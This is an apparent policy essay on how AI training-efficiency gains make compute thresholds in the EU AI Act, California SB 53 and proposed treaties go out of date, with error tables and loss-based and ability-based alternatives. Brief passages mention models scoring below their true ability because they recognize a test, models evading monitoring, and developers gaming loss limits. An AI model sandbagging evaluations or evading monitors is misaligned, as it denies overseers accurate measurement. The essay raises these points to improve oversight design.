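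These ranges are too narrow because they treat the share as known exactly. If a 40% share could actually be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the estimate could be anywhere from 8 to 13. If a 10% share could be 5% or 15%, the estimate could range from 27 to 80. The ranges should be wider still because several techniques may become public together, in one paper or leak.

Even an accurate count of the unknown techniques wouldn't give the efficiency gain. Six techniques would together raise efficiency about 1.8-fold if each raised it 1.1-fold, and more than 11-fold if each raised it 1.5-fold. The techniques that developers guard most carefully probably raise efficiency more than average.

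### Where the comparison breaks down

The correction works only for reports that eventually arrive. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) explains that the analyst has to set a maximum delay long enough to cover all likely reports. Some training techniques may stay secret permanently. No maximum delay would cover them, and they would be missing from the data used to estimate the share.

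Suppose developers adopt 20 techniques a year, of which four become public within the year, four become public later and 12 never do. An estimator who studies past techniques sees only the eight that became public. Half of those did so within a year, so the estimator divides the four techniques known from the latest year by 50% and concludes that developers adopted eight. They actually adopted 20, of which only 20% became public within the year.

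Delays also look too short when the slowest reports have not yet appeared, a problem that *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) calls right truncation. The problem is worse when the number of new techniques is growing, because more of the known techniques are then recent ones that were reported quickly. Statisticians can correct for techniques that are reported late, but not for those that are never reported.

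An auditor with access to a developer's records could calculate the missing share by listing the techniques the developer adopted in an earlier year and counting how many have since become public. Publishing only the percentage would keep the techniques secret. Even one such audit would provide a benchmark for AI estimates, as tax records do for the payroll survey, though the share might differ widely between companies.

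Without audits, estimators of AI efficiency have no later figure to check their estimates against. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used employers' tax records to learn that its March 2025 jobs figure was 862,000 too high. OpenAI has not published a comparable record of GPT-4's training compute.

The small number of AI models is another obstacle. The GDP model uses 200 series, so errors peculiar to one series largely cancel out. In four years of Epoch AI's data, only 17 AI models set a new record, so one developer's failed training run can look like a slowdown of the whole field.

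Data on AI efficiency may also be missing for different reasons than economic data. The Kalman smoother ignores missing values, which is reasonable when an industrial production figure is missing because it is due out next week. But a developer may stop publishing its losses because of what they show. Even developers that hide nothing can change their behaviour once the figures have consequences. Anthropic says it would expect its own published measurements to shift if companies coordinated on pacing AI development.

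Outside estimators could still adopt the practices of a statistical office with little effort. They could publish efficiency estimates on fixed dates, keep every version, and re-estimate past years with each release, stating whether the data or the method had changed. After several years, they could see how far first estimates tend to move and in which direction. They would not detect an error shared by every version, such as one caused by a secret technique that no outsider ever learned about.

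## How out of date is a recalibrated compute threshold, and how can it allow for the delay?

Even with better statistics, a regulator has to set a threshold from old evidence and then leave it in place until the next review. Developers keep improving their methods from the date of the evidence until that review, so the error is largest just before the threshold changes. If efficiency improves by a factor of three to six each year, a threshold can end up 10 to 50 times too high.

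### How the error grows

Suppose a regulator wants to cover every model at least as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using the methods of January 2026. Its evidence is a year old, so the threshold that takes effect in January 2027 is still 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer can by then reach the same capability with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By January 2028, just before the next review, 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, and the threshold is 36 times too high.

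In general,

error = g^(L + R)

where g is the yearly efficiency gain, L is the age of the evidence in years when the threshold takes effect, and R is the number of years the threshold stands. L counts from developers' first use of the newest methods that the evidence covers.

| Yearly gain (g) | L + R = 1 year | 1.5 years | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 5× | 9× |
| 6× | 6× | 15× | 36× |
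| 10× | 10× | 32× | 100× |

The age of the evidence when a threshold takes effect (L) and the time between reviews (R) count equally, so reviewing the threshold six months sooner helps as much as using evidence that is six months newer. In the data filter example, L is 20 months. If the regulator reviews the threshold twice a year, as Erben and colleagues advise, L + R is 26 months. The error then reaches 11-fold if efficiency grows threefold a year, and 49-fold if it grows sixfold.

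These errors apply to developers with the best methods. A developer that is a year behind needs more compute to reach the same capability, so the threshold is less wrong for its models. Measured in capability, the errors are also smaller than they look. By the Rosetta Stone paper's estimate of how capability rises with compute, a 36-fold error in compute corresponds to about 0.6 units of capability, or 13 months of progress at the frontier.

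### Building in an expected rate

A regulator can lower the threshold in advance by the gain it expects. If it assumes a yearly gain of h, the remaining error is

error = (g / h)^(L + R)

If the regulator assumes threefold and the truth is sixfold, the threshold is four times too high after two years, instead of 36 times.

| Assumed yearly gain | True gain 3× | True gain 6× | True gain 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
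| None | 9× too high | 36× too high | 100× too high |
| 3× | Correct | 4× too high | 11× too high |
| 6× | 4× too low | Correct | 3× too high |
| 10× | 11× too low | 3× too low | Correct |

If the rate of progress were constant and known, a regulator could fully correct for a delay of any length. The delay does most harm when the pace changes unexpectedly. Doubling the pace squares the yearly gain, so a threefold gain becomes ninefold. A regulator that still assumed threefold would be off by a factor of nine after two years, the same error as if the pace had stayed at threefold and the regulator had made no allowance for the delay. METR found that the pace roughly doubled at Anthropic, though it measured ability, not training efficiency.

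Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains is a problem even when the rate is steady. The Rosetta Stone paper gives a range of 1 to 50 times a year, which compounds to between 1 and 2,500 times over two years. Allowing for the top of that range would lower a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to 4 × 10²² FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

### Should a threshold fall or rise?

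Many proposals to update thresholds would raise them. Compute used for notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, so more models cross any fixed threshold each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from similar projections that regulators would have to either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

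The two kinds of update quickly diverge. Suppose that each year the largest training runs grow fourfold and efficiency improves sixfold. After one year, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ FLOP must fall to 1.7 × 10²⁵ to cover the same abilities, but rise to 4 × 10²⁶ to keep the same position relative to the largest runs. The second figure is 24 times the first.

Whether the threshold should fall or rise depends on the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers are worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because that ability is no less dangerous when it takes less compute to achieve. If they want to inspect only the few leading developers, a rising threshold makes sense, as long as the leaders also have the largest training runs. Anthropic's disclosure that it had advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP weakens that assumption.

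### How quickly the rules can change

In the European Union, the Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, they have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The Commission doesn't have to wait for a scheduled review, so it can respond fairly quickly, although preparing a proposal also takes time.

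The Act also counts compute broadly, including compute used for "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning", according to the law journal article. A developer therefore cannot get under the threshold just by moving work from pretraining to a later stage.

California's procedure is slower. SB 53 originally let the state's attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. Lawmakers removed that power and instead asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first recommendations. The legislature then has to pass a bill, and ordinary bills take effect the following 1 January. The first review is therefore unlikely to change the threshold before 2028,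 unless two-thirds of each house vote to make the bill effective immediately.

The next table gives favourable cases, in which an estimate of the newest methods appears 14 months after their first use and officials act on it the same day. The European case adds three months for objections and six months until the next change, and the Californian case adds a year for each.

| Rule | Threshold | Who decides | L + R | Error at 3× a year | Error at 6× a year |
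|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 23 months | 8× | 31× |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Legislature, after yearly advice | 38 months | 32× | 290× |

California's review may also raise the threshold. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a response to "scope creep", where the law covers more and more developers. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page states the aim of covering developers who are "themselves at the frontier", which suggests a threshold that keeps up with the leading developers.

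Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, the department should favour definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. These aims conflict because outsiders often can't check a developer's training compute and can test a model's ability only once the model exists.

For now, an outdated threshold in California mainly causes the state to miss information. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before lawmakers decide on further action. The National Law Review explains that the most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But the state is planning mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the same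 threshold decides who must meet those standards, an outdated one will have more serious consequences. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois as well.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty with a much stricter limit. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Even that cap would weaken quickly. If training efficiency rose sixfold each year, after two years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what previously took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

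The draft treaty would therefore also lower g by restricting research into more efficient training. Enforcing that would be hard because, as Barnett found, many innovations take very little hardware to develop. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, instead relies on lowering international compute limits as algorithms improve, so it needs timely efficiency estimates.

### Anthropic's case for 10²⁵

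When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers' models. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that a draft federal bill leaked in October was a translation of its existing policy proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices. His statement is quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

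In arguing for the lower threshold, McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ FLOP alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. IT之家, in its account, doesn't name the model or say how much compute it took. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered the model only if it took more than that, so the case is better evidence against the old threshold than for the new one.

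Cutting the threshold tenfold offsets about 25 months of efficiency gains at threefold a year, or 15 months at sixfold. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, about 15 months before Anthropic's December disclosure. If efficiency has improved sixfold a year since the signing, training with 10²⁵ FLOP now achieves roughly what 10²⁶ FLOP did then. If a new law set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP but took another year to come into force, and gains continued at that rate, the threshold would by then be six times too high to match the 2025 standard.

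According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, so leaving out later training does not explain why its figures are low. The recommendation applies only to large developers, which partly answers David Sacks's concern about startups, but it leaves open how regulators would treat a small company with a very capable model.

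### Safety margins and scheduled cuts

A safety margin is a deliberate reduction of the threshold to allow for gains that the regulator can't yet see. A larger margin misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones. Suppose that testing a model costs $1 million and catching a dangerous one prevents $1 billion of harm. Lowering a threshold for testing is then worthwhile if more than one in 1,000 of the newly covered models is dangerous. (All these costs are invented.)

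A compute cap needs a different margin because it bans the models above it. If banning a harmless model loses $500 million of value, lowering the cap is worthwhile only if more than one in three of the newly banned models is dangerous. But if a dangerous model would do $1 trillion of harm, about one in 2,000 is enough. So people who disagree about how bad the worst outcomes could be will disagree about the margin, even if they agree about efficiency.

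A regulator can also schedule cuts in advance. To offset a threefold yearly gain, it would cut the threshold by about 24% every quarter, which lowers a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²⁴ after a year. If a review then finds that the gain was sixfold in the year covered by the new evidence, the regulator also halves the threshold and decides whether to make later cuts larger. Developers can plan around scheduled cuts, especially if the threshold on the day a training run starts applies to the whole run. The scheduled cuts also don't depend on what a developer reveals, so they don't add to the ratchet effect.

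But if progress slows, the schedule will cover harmless models until someone corrects it. Scheduled cuts also can't continue indefinitely. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that fell sixfold a year would reach 1.3 × 10²² FLOP after five years, which is less than Microsoft used for phi-2. Many universities and small companies could train a model of that size, so the threshold would no longer single out a few developers. Secret projects would also be harder to detect. A commenter on backslashN's thread concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that an international pause like the one proposed in Plan A couldn't last as long as its authors had hoped.

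### Faster evidence and faster decisions

An emergency power would let a regulator lower the threshold within weeks of strong evidence that training efficiency has jumped. Such evidence can be wrong, as the false alarms in the Rosetta Stone simulations showed, so emergency cuts should expire after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless further evidence supports them. Even a temporary cut could disrupt a developer that had already reserved chips for a large training run.

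Confidential reporting would shorten the wait for evidence. A developer could tell the regulator about an important gain soon after its own tests confirmed it. In the data filter example, it might report the threefold saving three months after first use, 11 months before the public estimate appears. The next table compares the options, assuming the regulator normally takes six months to act and one month in an emergency. The threshold stays in force for six months in every case.

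| Procedure | Age of evidence when threshold takes effect | Error at 3× a year | Error at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public estimate, normal review | 20 months | 11× | 49× |
| Public estimate, emergency revision | 15 months | 7× | 23× |
| Confidential report, normal review | 9 months | 4× | 9× |
| Confidential report, emergency revision | 4 months | 2.5× | 4.5× |
| Public estimate, normal review, threefold yearly gain built in | 20 months | None | 4.5× |
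| Confidential report, emergency revision, threefold yearly gain built in | 4 months | None | 1.8× |

If the true yearly gain is sixfold, building an assumed threefold gain into the threshold reduces the error as much as confidential reporting and emergency revision combined, and it requires no new access to companies. Fresh evidence is more valuable when the assumed gain is further from the true one. If the true gain is tenfold a year, assuming a threefold gain leaves an error of about 14-fold, compared with 7-fold for the two faster procedures together.

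An adjustment based on confidential evidence is harder to defend in public. Developers facing a stricter threshold will want to know the reason, and a court may ask for it. The regulator could publish only the size of the adjustment and have an independent panel confirm that the evidence supports it. The regulator would also need good security, because a collection of every leading company's best methods would attract spies.

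Evaluators inside companies could look for gains without waiting for a report, perhaps by comparing the company's previous and current methods on small models every quarter. Anthropic plans to have its resident evaluators verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor important figures, and training efficiency could be one of those figures. The main drawbacks are that this would require skilled staff and that the evaluators would depend on the company for access, as METR did in its study of Anthropic.

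### Limits based on loss

A limit on pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require an efficiency estimate. If a developer finds a way to reach that loss with a third of the compute, the limit still applies.

Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current practice of checking a model's written reasoning. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, whether people or AI systems do the research behind it. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November 2026. At the pace since February, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a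 half months and 0.68 in about four, so a limit in that range would have to be set soon.

Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member, who posts as Tenobrus, as being unsure that loss was exactly the right measure. Tenobrus still thought it was much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from efficiency.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them:

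- Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.
- Developers can change the figure by adjusting how they train a model or format the test.
- A limit would shift effort towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

A limit on loss would therefore go out of date too, but more slowly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same pretraining loss. Their capability rose about half as fast as that of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true at the frontier, models held to a fixed loss limit would take two years to make about one year's worth of frontier progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to closed models, especially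 under a limit that left reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as the main ways to improve.

Comparing companies is difficult but probably possible. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make Anthropic's models seem closer to a shared limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this wasn't hard. Measuring loss per byte, as DeepSeek did, would remove most of the difference.

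Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would have infinite loss on any text containing that letter. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and data. They could also train the model briefly to see whether its loss falls suspiciously fast.

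Larsen and colleagues also worry that a developer at the limit could keep discovering better methods without using them, and then improve very quickly if it breaks the limit or the limit is relaxed. They add that someone could steal the unused methods, but they would still support the proposal, preferably with restrictions on discovering new methods as well. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues for limiting compute instead, because the aim should be to slow AI research as a whole and not just the training of the most capable models.

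### Limits based on tested ability, with compute as a first filter

According to oaoage, Kaplan would combine measures of models' general ability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Pachocki's proposal also allows for measurements besides loss, so the two companies' positions are closer than they would be if one used only loss and the other only ability. McCandlish also wants rules to account for what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

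A great advantage of testing ability directly is that efficiency gains don't make the limit out of date. A model that can carry out a dangerous cyberattack is over the limit whether it took 10²⁶ or 10²⁴ FLOP to train. But testers can only examine a model that already exists, and by then its developer may have used it for months or someone may have stolen it. Tests also stop distinguishing between models once they all score near the maximum, and a model may score below its true ability because the testers used poor tools or because it recognized the test. A regulator that relied on ability alone would have to test every new model, including thousands that pose no serious risk.

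Compute is more useful as a first filter, which is how the law journal article recommends using it. A regulator could require notice before any training run above a fairly low threshold, use loss during training to forecast how capable the model will be, and save the most thorough tests for the strongest models. A threshold set somewhat too low would then cause extra paperwork and some unnecessary tests, but wouldn't ban anything.

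A threshold that is too high would still let dangerous models through. To check for this, the regulator could test a random sample of models below the threshold every quarter, along with any that outsiders report as unusually strong. If one of them has a dangerous ability, its training compute is an upper bound on the compute that ability requires. The regulator can then move the threshold below that figure without waiting for an estimate of the yearly rate of progress. This works best for open-weight models with known training compute, because a developer that keeps its strongest model private can also keep it out of the sample unless the law requires access.
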